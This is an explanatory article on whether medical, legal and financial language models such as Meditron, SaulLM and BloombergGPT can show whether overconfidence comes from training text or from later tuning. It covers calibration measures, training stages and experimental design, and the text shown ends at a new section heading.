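# Medical, legal and financial language models as tests of whether training text causes overconfidence

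## What is a domain-adapted language model, and what does it mean for one to be overconfident?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with additional training in answering requests. Developers train a domain-adapted language model on material from a single profession, most often medicine, law or finance, so that it handles that profession's questions better than a general model would.

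Overconfidence is a common fault of general models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models trivia, reading, logic and other questions, and asked each for the probability that its answer was right. The models reported 88% on average and were right 79% of the time. The pretraining-data explanation is that models learn their certainty from the text they are trained on. The post-training explanation is that it comes from the later tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Domain-adapted models offer a way to test these explanations, because some of them differ from a general model only in having been trained on more professional text. But models called "medical" or "legal" can be made by quite different procedures, and "confidence" can refer to several quantities that may differ by tens of percentage points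 on the same answer.

### Pretraining

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. As the network processes text, it assigns a probability at every position to each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Training does this by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.11 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.01.

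*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that this penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If pathology reports with a certain opening go on to "benign" in six cases out of ten, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving "benign" a probability of 60%. Pretraining therefore rewards matching the text rather than exaggerating, but the text may express more certainty than the facts support. The paper, which studied image and document classifiers, also describes how overconfidence can arise. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can still lower the penalty by raising the network's confidence, and its accuracy on new examples does not justify the increase.

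Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-documented recent example of how much text goes into training a language model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", then 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places midtraining between pretraining and later tuning, and lists expanding a model into new domains as a purpose of midtraining. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included example instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix, so even the "base" model, the one that exists before any tuning, has had some practice with assistant-style text.

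A developer who wants a professional model can include professional text at this first stage. Bloomberg, the financial data company, did this with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a training corpus of 363 billion tokens of English financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text, which makes it 51% financial. Most of the financial text, 298 billion tokens, came from a crawl of websites with financially relevant content. News supplied 38 billion tokens, company filings 14 billion, press releases 9 billion, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis only 5 billion.

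Wu and colleagues ended training after 569 billion of the 709 billion available tokens, because the loss on held-out text had stopped improving. If the mix was even throughout, about 292 billion of the tokens used in training were financial. The general half of the collection also contained professional writing, including 21 billion tokens of biomedical papers from PubMed Central and nearly 11 billion of legal documents.

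BloombergGPT was trained from random initial parameters rather than by continued pretraining, so it has no parent model. Wu and colleagues copied the design of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, but did not reuse its trained parameters. They compared BloombergGPT with BLOOM and two other general models, GPT-NeoX and OPT, which differ from it in size, general training text and amount of training. BLOOM, for instance, has 176 billion parameters. If BloombergGPT turned out more or less confident than BLOOM, the financial text would be one of several possible causes.

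### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, a developer takes a finished general model and trains it further on raw text from one profession, using the same next-token prediction objective as before. The text contains no special questions or answers. This training shifts the model's probabilities toward the vocabulary, facts and phrasing of the new text. The general model is called the parent, and the adapted model and its parent form a matched pair when both are given the same test.

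Meditron, from the Swiss university EPFL, is the standard medical example. It was made by further training the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a general model from Meta. Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, collected 48.1 billion tokens of text, used 46.7 billion for training and kept the rest for checking progress. Full research papers make up 40.7 billion of the training tokens and abstracts 5.48 billion. Clinical guidelines, 46,469 documents from 16 sources such as the World Health Organization, make up only 107 million, less than a quarter of one percent, although descriptions of Meditron usually mention them alongside PubMed articles as if the two were comparable in size. So if the extra training changed Meditron's confidence, it did so with text that came almost entirely from research papers and included very little instruction to doctors.

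The remaining 420 million tokens, about 1%, are general web text, code, books and encyclopedia articles. A network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in a small share of the old kind of text, called replay, counteracts this. In trial runs on the 7-billion-parameter model, Hernández Cano and colleagues found that replay also helped on the medical tests.

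SaulLM-7B, from the company Equall and several universities, is the legal counterpart. It is based on Mistral 7B, a general model from the French company Mistral AI. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024), in *SaulLM-7B*, gathered about 94 billion tokens from court opinions, statutes, parliamentary proceedings, patents and other legal sources, and kept roughly 30 billion after removing duplicates and damaged text. One of the most frequent ten-word sequences in the cleaned text is "have been obvious to one of ordinary skill in the", a stock phrase of patent examiners. The sources also overlap with finance, since 5 billion of the tokens gathered before cleaning came from EDGAR, the American database of company filings that supplied most of the filings for BloombergGPT.

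General text from Wikipedia, GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange makes up about 2% of the SaulLM-7B mix. Mistral AI has not disclosed what Mistral 7B was trained on, so the choice of this text as replay material is a guess. Colombo and colleagues also added two public collections of instructions with answers, because they had found conversational data useful at this stage. SaulLM-7B before its own tuning is therefore a nearly pure case of training on extra legal text.

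The larger versions, with 54 and 141 billion parameters, are built on the two Mixtral models, also from Mistral AI. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024), in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, give three figures for the size of the legal corpus: over 540 billion tokens in the abstract, 500 billion "before cleaning and deduplication" in the text, and a total of 520 billion in the table of sources, of which 400 billion is legal material from the web. Eleven of the other entries in that table exactly repeat the uncleaned figures for SaulLM-7B, which cleaning had cut by two thirds, so the larger models were probably trained on well below 500 billion tokens of distinct legal text.

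Colombo and colleagues again included about 2% general replay and some instruction data in their mix, and this time added 5% mathematics to preserve the models' reasoning. Near the end of the stage, as they reduced the size of the training steps, they also added a set of legal instructions and a set of general conversations, so "raw legal text" only loosely describes the training data at that point.

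### Instruction tuning and preference tuning

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow an exam question with an answer or with another exam question. Testers therefore put a few solved questions before the real one, which makes an answer the natural continuation. Hernández Cano and colleagues tested the raw Meditron models this way.

Instruction tuning makes the workaround unnecessary. The model now trains on requests paired with example answers, in a fixed format that marks who is speaking. It still learns by predicting the next token, but the penalty is usually computed only on the answer, as it was when Hernández Cano and colleagues tuned Meditron on exam questions. Training therefore moves the parameters toward producing answers that resemble the examples in length, format and tone as well as content. Instruction tuning uses far less data than pretraining.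 For SaulLM-7B-Instruct, Colombo and colleagues used about 600,000 general instructions and an additional set of legal conversations.

Those conversations were synthetic rather than taken from lawyers. A program wrote the first three turns from a legal document and its labels, such as its type and date. Two copies of an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B then continued the conversation, one as the user and one as the assistant, so any confidence in the answers came partly from another language model.

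Domain tuning of this kind trains a model on questions and answers from one profession. It differs from continued pretraining even when the underlying material is the same, and the name Meditron now covers models made both ways. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tuned six general, instruction-tuned models on 534,000 medical questions and answers, with no stage of raw text in between. About 130,000 of these examples come from clinical guidelines that the first Meditron project had collected. That project trained on the guidelines' original text in 2023, whereas for MeditronFO an open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, turned them into multiple-choice cases and wrote the answers. On these examples, MeditronFO models therefore learn from gpt-oss-120b's wording instead of that of the committees that drafted the guidelines.

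Preference tuning usually comes after instruction tuning. It uses a set of requests, each with two or more answers and a judgment about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a scoring model on these judgments and then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model to produce answers that were judged better, rather than to predict the next words of a text. If the judges prefer assured answers, the model's answers become more assured, and the procedure doesn't check that assurance against accuracy unless the judges do.

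Colombo and colleagues left preference training out of SaulLM-7B because early experiments showed no meaningful gain. They added it for the 54- and 141-billion-parameter models. After training these models on about a million general instructions and a new set of synthetic legal ones, they applied DPO to general preference data and to invented legal scenarios. An instruction-tuned Mixtral model picked the better legal answer based on factual accuracy, relevance and logical coherence. They announced the release of a base, an instruction-tuned and a preference-tuned version, so in principle anyone can test the stages separately.

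The tuning stages after pretraining, together called post-training, do not have a fixed order. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. OLMo 2 7B went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Apertus 1.5 8B had the reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning. Any of these stages may differ between a domain-adapted assistant and the general one it is compared with.

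### Answer probability and stated confidence

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. There are two common ways to measure its confidence. One is to read the probability of its answer from the model's output, which is called the answer probability. The other is to ask the model how confident it is. Its reply, given as a number or in words such as "almost certainly", is called the stated confidence.

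Answer probability depends on how the tester calculates it, even though it seems the more objective of the two measures. Suppose the prompt for a four-option exam question ends with "Answer:", and the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.30, the letters A, C and D a combined 0.20, and everything else, such as a line break or the word "The", 0.50. The answer probability of B is then 0.30. If the tester counts only the four letters, it is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.60. Testers use both calculations under the same name. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) calculated both for five small instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks, and the choice changed the measured calibration error by an average of 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that difference arose because they had scored answers inconsistently. With one consistent rule, it was 0.114, which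 is still large.

When the answer is a name or a phrase, the probabilities of several tokens have to be combined. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take their geometric mean, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. They show that this score depends heavily on the text before the answer. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they kept every answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers scored an average of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. With the bare question, the average score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20.

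So the same models, giving the same answers, can appear underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt. This is a strong reason to distrust any single figure for the confidence of a medical or legal model, and to test an adapted model and its parent with identical prompts. That is easy with two raw models but harder with a raw model and an assistant, because the assistant is designed for prompts in its own chat format.

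Stated confidence can also be unreliable. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their five models to give a probability between 0 and 1 after each answer. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with up to ten options per question, the stated probability was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the answer probability for the same questions. On four easier benchmarks, neither measure was consistently better calibrated. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable number for only 0.2% of the items in a test on film reviews.

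Answer probabilities can be measured in any model, at any stage of training. A raw model can also be asked how certain it is, but it has had little or no training in answering such questions. Kim and Kang still repeated their main analysis on the untuned versions of their five models. A result about answer probabilities helps show how a training stage changed the model's predictions. It doesn't show how confident the resulting assistant will sound, and patients and clients see only its words.

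### Calibration and the direction of the error

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. In the usual example, given by Guo and colleagues, 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Formally, an answer with confidence p has probability p of being correct, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bands of similar confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each band. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between the two, with each band weighted by its number of answers:

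ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in band m, accₘ is the share of those answers that are correct, and confₘ is their mean confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 exam questions, and the tester uses three bands of equal width.

| Confidence band | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
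| 0 to 33% | 20 | 30% | 7 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| 33 to 67% | 30 | 55% | 15 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 67 to 100% | 50 | 90% | 37 | 74% | 0.16 | 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.080 |

The ECE is 0.010 + 0.015 + 0.080 = 0.105. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by about ten percentage points, and most of that gap comes from the answers with the highest confidence.

The formula takes absolute values, so the total doesn't show that the model was underconfident in the lowest band and overconfident in the other two. To recover the direction, Michael and colleagues use a simpler measure from psychology, the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence. In the example, mean confidence is 67.5% and accuracy is 59%, so the gap is +8.5 points. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident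 part. Applying the same idea to the three bands gives 0.095 for the overconfident part and 0.010 for the underconfident part. These add up to the ECE, and subtracting the second from the first gives the gap.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a model's confidence is above or below its accuracy, so comparing the ECE of a general model and its domain-adapted version can miss a change from underconfidence to overconfidence. Suppose a general model answers 100 legal questions with 60% confidence each and gets 70 right. After further training on legal text, it answers them with 80% confidence and again gets 70 right. The ECE is 0.10 both times, although the model's confidence has risen by 20 percentage points and its confidence minus its accuracy has gone from −10 to +10 points.

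A low ECE doesn't show that a model is good. A model that has learned nothing about medicine could give each of four options a probability of 25%. It would get about 25 of 100 questions right, so its confidence would match its accuracy and its ECE would be close to zero. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the more general claim that a classifier can reach a perfect score by ignoring its input and always outputting the overall frequency of each class. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), such a classifier can even score better on a finite test than an honest, better-informed forecaster, because the forecaster's varied predictions leave more room for sampling error.

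A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be inaccurate. Among the five models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested on MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest ECE for answer probability, 0.085, but answered only 22.7% of the questions correctly, the second-worst result. Phi-4-mini was the most accurate, at 29.4%, and had an ECE of 0.192 on the same measure. When Llama-3.2-3B was asked to state its confidence, it vastly overstated its chances of being correct, with an ECE of 0.625. A reader who saw only its ECE for answer probability would think it was well calibrated.

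Grouping answers into bands makes the ECE somewhat less accurate. If half the answers in a band are overconfident and the other half underconfident, their errors cancel and are left out of the ECE, a problem that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) discusses. The result also depends on the number of bands. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model that is uniformly very confident can get a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

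The overconfidence gap avoids the problem of direction, but it combines confidence and accuracy, which training can change separately. If medical text raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65% while its confidence stays at 70%, the gap halves. Question difficulty also affects the gap, because harder questions lower accuracy more than they lower confidence. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death and state the chance of being right to within a year, the average stated chance was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Nearly all the same models were underconfident on easy science questions. Finding out whether professional text made a model more confident requires separate figures for its mean confidence and accuracy, and the same figures for its parent model on the same questions.

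## How can extra domain text test where overconfidence comes from?

The pretraining-data explanation attributes overconfident professional answers to a model's training text. It has two versions, which predict opposite results when a model is trained on more professional text. According to the tone explanation, models copy the assured way doctors, lawyers and analysts write, so training on more of their text should make a model sound even more confident. According to the knowledge explanation, models have had too little professional text and give firm answers to questions they cannot answer well, so more text should raise accuracy and narrow the overconfidence gap. The post-training explanation attributes overconfidence to instruction and preference tuning, so further training on raw text should change little.

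### The rival explanations and their predictions

Professional writing varies in how confident it sounds, so the tone explanation predicts different effects from different texts. Colombo and colleagues report that a common phrase in SaulLM-7B's training text is "rejected under 35 U.S.C. 103 as being unpatentable over", which states a verdict. Research papers, which make up nearly all of Meditron's extra text, often use "may" and "suggests". If models copy the tone of their training text, SaulLM-7B should sound more confident than its parent model, while Meditron might well sound less confident than its own. If confidence rose by a similar amount in both, it would be hard to attribute the rise to tone.

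Tone should also affect stated confidence far more than answer probability. A model trained on "drug A is the treatment of choice" and one trained on "drug A may be preferable" both become more likely to pick drug A in an exam. The assured version might raise the probability a little further because it leaves out the alternatives, but the models would differ mainly in how they phrase their advice. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues more generally that a stated confidence is just more generated text. Its wording reflects how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do.

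How strongly a model words its answers can be almost unrelated to how accurate they are. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) sorted models' answers to a translated general-knowledge exam by how strongly they were worded. Two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether the wording was strong or weak. The 70-billion-parameter model got 39% of its strongly worded answers wrong, and the 8-billion-parameter model got 49% wrong.

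Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training text that influences a model's stated confidence. They put 4,817 questions to several open models and had each model give the probability that its answer was right. For each question, they searched the training data for ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave. For every document they computed a gradient, which describes how small changes inside the model would change its error in predicting that document. They compared this with the gradient for the model's own exchange, and took a closer match to mean that the document had more influence. They then counted how often a document on the topic had more estimated influence than a document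 about confidence, and divided by how often it had less. A ratio below 1 means that the text about confidence had the larger estimated influence more often.

The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B, but 1.42 for OLMo 2 7B and 1.16 for the first OLMo 7B. Later tuning stages changed the ratios but generally didn't move a model across 1, which fits an origin in pretraining. These results give some support to the tone explanation in one model of three, but the method provides only weak evidence. It finds documents by shared words, so it misses relevant text with a different vocabulary. It also estimates how strongly a document affects the reply, but not whether the document raised or lowered the stated number. When Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the gradient calculation, the ratio for OLMo 2 13B only fell from 0.78 to 0.75. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally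 mean that the ratio depends more on the question and the prompt than on the confidence they were trying to explain.

The knowledge explanation assumes that confidence rises less than accuracy. A model that learns a drug's side effects should become more certain about them as well as more often right, which would leave the gap between confidence and accuracy unchanged. The gap narrows if the model was already giving wrong answers at 80% confidence and now gives right ones at 80%.

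The extra text must also be new to the model. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, point out that general models may already have trained on much of the medical literature, perhaps including the documents that developers later add. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024), in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, think the same may be true of their legal collection, most of which came from public sources. If so, continued pretraining partly repeats text the model has already seen, and finding no change is only weak evidence against the knowledge explanation.

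The post-training explanation allows extra domain text to change accuracy. If tuning fixes stated confidence near 90% whatever the model has learned, any gain in accuracy narrows the gap between the two. A large gap before tuning would not fit this explanation, nor would a gap after tuning that depends on which profession's prose the model trained on.

| Explanation | Accuracy after more raw domain text | Answer probability | Stated confidence |
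|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | No change from tone itself | Little change, perhaps a small rise | Rises after assured text, falls after hedged text; the gap moves with it |
| Knowledge | Rises | Rises less than accuracy, so the gap narrows | Stays level or rises less than accuracy, so the gap narrows |
| Post-training | May rise | Roughly follows accuracy until tuning begins | Little change from the text; tuning opens a gap whatever the text |

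More than one of these can be true at once. A legal corpus could teach a model both the law and how to write like a patent examiner, and the two would then change the gap in opposite directions.

### Splitting a change in the gap

Because effects can cancel, the gap has to come apart into its two components. Write C for mean confidence and A for accuracy, with 0 for the parent and 1 for the adapted model. The overconfidence gap is C − A, so

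change in gap = (C₁ − A₁) − (C₀ − A₀) = (C₁ − C₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

or, in words, the change in mean confidence minus the change in accuracy. Suppose a parent answers medical questions with 60% accuracy and 75% mean confidence, and compare two possible results of further training.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Adapted, with better accuracy | 66% | 80% | 14 points |
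| Adapted, with the same accuracy | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

Confidence rises by 5 points in both cases. If accuracy rises by 6 points, the model becomes slightly less overconfident. A calibrated learner would gain 6 points of confidence from the same improvement, so the tone of the training text isn't needed to explain the 5-point rise. If accuracy stays at 60%, no improvement justifies the extra confidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widens by 5 points. A user who hears only the answers would notice the same increase in confidence in both cases.

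A one-point change in the gap, as in the first case, is too small to trust. MedQA has 1,273 test questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. At 60% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy figure alone is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,273), or about 1.4 points. On the 100 medical genetics questions in MMLU, a common multiple-choice exam, it is about 5 points. Giving the parent and the adapted model the same questions reduces the error of the comparison, but not by enough to make a one-point change meaningful.

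The 20-point result also needs a closer look, because average confidence can rise in different ways. A 5-point rise could mean that confidence went up by 5 points on every answer, right or wrong, which would look like a change of manner. It could also mean that confidence went up by about 8 points on right answers and not at all on wrong ones, in which case the model would have become better at telling them apart. Reporting mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers would distinguish these cases. Another check is to keep only the questions to which both models give the same answer. Both models have the same accuracy on those questions, so any change in the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from confidence, though these questions tend to be easier.

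### Why next-token training should favour calibration

There is a theoretical reason to expect raw text to leave answer probabilities roughly calibrated. Log loss, the penalty used in next-token training, is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by giving the true probability. Suppose an outcome occurs with frequency q and the model gives it probability p. The average penalty is

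L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only where p = q. On either side of that point the penalty grows. By contrast, a rule that paid a model p points for a right answer and took nothing off for a wrong one would be improper, because claiming 100% would always pay best.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from single tokens to whole answers. They sample 50 answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, so that phrasing doesn't affect it. They then consider a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If it lowered the probability of its top answer to 60% whenever it was 70% confident, its average loss, with all other answers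 counted together, would fall from −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 to 0.673. Training that minimises the loss should produce such a simple adjustment, and a model whose loss can't be lowered in this way is calibrated.

They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its confidence levels would lower its loss on the test questions. They then assume, with partial support from earlier theory, that the model learns every easily learned adjustment during pretraining. Finally, they argue that these adjustments are easy to learn when the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. A model can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?" It is much less plausible for a problem that takes a page of working, because the model has to write out the steps before it arrives at an answer.

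Continued pretraining uses the same loss as the original pretraining, so it should push a model toward calibration on legal or medical prose. The loss on such prose does fall. Colombo and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, on legal documents that appeared after the models' training data was collected. The median perplexity was 8.69 for SaulLM-7B and 9.20 for Mistral 7B. But the loss can fall because a model knows more about what lawyers write as well as because its probabilities are better calibrated, so this result does not show that the model is well calibrated, even on legal text.

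A model that matches its training text also reproduces the text's mistakes, such as advice in old papers that doctors have since abandoned. Nakkiran and colleagues accept a similar limit and would expect models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because it doesn't resemble the models' training text.

Research papers and court opinions seldom contain text in exam format, with a case description, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". If a model put too much probability on the letter B after "Answer:", this would add almost nothing to its loss during training on papers, so the training would do little to correct the error. The argument covers a test only if simple adjustments could barely lower the model's loss on that test's questions, as well as on the training text as a whole. A low average loss over billions of tokens does not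 guarantee this for a thousand exam questions.

The content of the questions can also differ from the training text. A legal model may assign 90% probability to a rule that its training documents applied almost without exception. That confidence would match the documents but be too high for a question from another country or from the year after the legislature changed the rule.

The argument fails when a model overfits, even if neither format nor content has changed, because it concerns loss on new text and training lowers loss on the text the model trains on. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why image classifiers, like those that Guo and colleagues studied, are often overconfident while pretrained language models are not. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves.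 Domain adaptation raises the risk somewhat, because professional collections are small and developers go through them more than once. Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024), in *BioMistral*, aimed for one and a half passes over 3 billion tokens, and Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, made two passes over a German medical collection. Neither figure is alarming, since Doll and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the danger at around four passes. However, a few thousand exam questions are much easier to memorise than collections of this size.

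Instruction tuning on example answers still uses log loss, so the argument applies in principle, with the example answers as the text to match. DPO and reinforcement learning use other objectives, so Nakkiran and colleagues see no reason to expect calibration after those stages, though their theory doesn't rule it out. Their measurements mostly agree with the theory.

The argument does not cover stated confidence, because log loss treats "I am 90% sure" as a string of tokens. Suppose that people who write those words are right 70% of the time. A model that learns to use the phrase exactly as they do gets the lowest possible penalty for it, and is overconfident by the same 20 points. So the same training can produce calibrated answer probabilities and overconfident wording, even when the optimisation works correctly. It is therefore unsafe to treat calibrated answer probabilities as evidence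 against the tone explanation, which is mainly about stated confidence.

### The ideal experiment

A clean test would start from one base model with public pretraining data and no instruction or preference tuning. The experimenter would make three versions of it, one with no extra text, one trained further on general text, and one trained further on the same number of tokens of domain text with the same settings. The experimenter would keep a raw copy of each version and give another copy identical post-training, making six models. All six would answer the same questions, and the experimenter would record accuracy, answer probability and stated confidence separately for each. The tuned models would take the test twice, once in their chat format and once with the plain prompt given to the raw models, so that the effects of the prompt would not be mistaken for differences between the models.

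The test includes a version trained on general text because further training can change a model whatever the text is about. In the German study, Doll and colleagues found that training on general German text alone raised scores on medical questions. Comparing domain text with general text, rather than with no extra text, removes this general effect and leaves only the part of the change that depends on the subject.

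Post-trained models need their own comparison. If pretraining leaves answer probabilities nearly calibrated, a parent model without post-training has almost no gap between confidence and accuracy for medical text to close, so the effect predicted by the knowledge explanation would not be visible there. The gap could shrink noticeably only in the post-trained models, if they are overconfident.

Suppose that stated confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points in the tuned version without extra text. If this gap rose to 22 points after legal text but stayed at 15 after general text, with no change in accuracy, that would favour the tone explanation. If it fell to 8 points after legal text because accuracy rose, that would favour the knowledge explanation. If the gap, measured by answer probability with the same plain prompt, were about 15 points in all three tuned versions and about 2 in the raw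 ones, that would suggest post-training is the cause.

Even this design can't separate the effects of tone and knowledge, because domain text such as a court opinion supplies both. The experimenter could separate them by adding two versions, for which a language model would rewrite the same documents once in a firm style and once in a hedged one, keeping the facts constant. The MeditronFO project used a language model to turn clinical guidelines into exam cases, which suggests that rewriting on this scale is feasible, although someone would have to check that the facts had not changed.

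### How real comparisons measure up

No published comparison of a domain-adapted model with its parent meets all these conditions, and many fail the first. Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical language models with the general models behind them, and describe each pair as differing only in extra medical pretraining, but their own list of training material contradicts this. Clinical Camel and three versions of Med42 trained on questions, answers and conversations. The developers of the two OpenBioLLM models have not disclosed their data. Of the four models that trained on raw medical text, BioMistral and BioMedGPT started from parents that were already assistants, which leaves only the two Meditron models.

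The table ranks these models and those from law and finance by how close they come to the ideal experiment. DeFineMed is the family of models from the German study.

| Model | Parent | Added material | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM-54B | Mixtral, presumably untuned | Legal text, with some mathematics, instructions and conversations | Raw text not pure; no general-text version |
| Meditron 7B and 70B | Llama 2, untuned | Medical papers and guidelines, 1% general material | No general-text version |
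| SaulLM-7B | Mistral 7B, untuned | Legal text with instruction collections | Instructions mixed into the text; parent's assistant had different tuning |
| DeFineMed (Qwen version) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | German medical web pages | Parent already tuned, but a general-text version exists |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Papers from PubMed Central | Parent already tuned; no general-text version |
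| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | PubMed papers | Same as BioMistral |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B, untuned | General chats, dialogues made from PubMed papers, 4,000 exam questions | Domain tuning, not raw text |
| Med42 | Llama 2 70B, untuned (v1); Llama 3 Instruct (v2) | Exam questions, flashcards, general conversations | Domain tuning that includes the test exams' own training questions |
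| OpenBioLLM 8B and 70B | Llama 3 8B; Llama 3 70B Instruct | Undisclosed | Unknown treatment |
| BloombergGPT | None | Financial and general text from the start | No matched pair |

SaulLM-54B comes first because Colombo and colleagues put a copy of Mixtral without the extra legal text through the same instruction tuning and DPO as the legal model, so they could compare models with and without that text after each of the two stages. The tuning data also contained legal examples, so the comparison shows what raw legal text adds to a model that gets legal tuning anyway. A more serious flaw is that the supposedly raw text included instructions and conversations, the kind of material that causes overconfidence according to the post-training explanation. The researchers also measured only accuracy, so anyone using this design to study confidence would have to run the models again.

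Comparing Meditron with Llama 2 best isolates the effect of extra raw text, because neither model had been tuned and both can take the same plain prompt. Jeong and colleagues also did part of the tuned half of the ideal experiment. They trained each medical model and its parent on the same sets of exam questions, choosing the best settings for each model separately, and scored accuracy. One of their procedures identified each model's answer by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, so it produced the data needed for a calibration study.

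SaulLM-7B can reasonably be compared with Mistral 7B before instruction tuning, but not after it, because Colombo and colleagues used their own general instruction tuning and Mistral AI's assistant was tuned differently. They also suspect that much of SaulLM-7B's strength before tuning comes from instruction collections included in its earlier training. Those collections could also explain any difference in confidence between the two models.

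When domain training starts from an assistant, as it did for BioMistral, further training on raw papers can weaken the behaviour the assistant learned in tuning. Doll and colleagues saw their models lose part of their ability to follow instructions, and blended each model's parameters with its parent's to restore some of it. If tuning causes overconfidence, weakening its effects should reduce overconfidence, and text about cookery might do this as well as medical text. So if BioMistral were less overconfident than its parent, that would fit both the knowledge explanation and the post-training explanation. The general-text version in the German study could help distinguish the two, but that study reports its exam results as accuracy. Labrak and colleagues compared the calibration of BioMistral and its parent, using answer probabilities calculated over the option letters alone. However, they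 reported expected calibration error, which doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

Clinical Camel and Med42 belong to a different experiment, on domain tuning. Their training teaches a model the format of exam questions, including that a definite answer follows, so a rise in confidence could come from the format as easily as from the medical content. Med42's training material also includes questions from MedQA and its Indian counterpart, MedMCQA, so Jeong and colleagues left it out of their discussion of medical-knowledge exams. The OpenBioLLM models might belong with either group.

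BloombergGPT could enter the comparison only if someone repeated its whole training run with general text in place of the financial half.

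## Does more medical text make a model more accurate?

According to the knowledge explanation, more medical text should narrow a model's overconfidence gap by raising its accuracy. Developers of medical models have usually reported that their models score higher on exams than the parent models. Most of these gains disappear when other researchers test both models under equal conditions. In English, a gain of a few points remains, mainly after both models have been trained on exam questions. The gains in German are larger, but they come partly from the additional German text rather than its medical content.

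### Ten medical models and their parents

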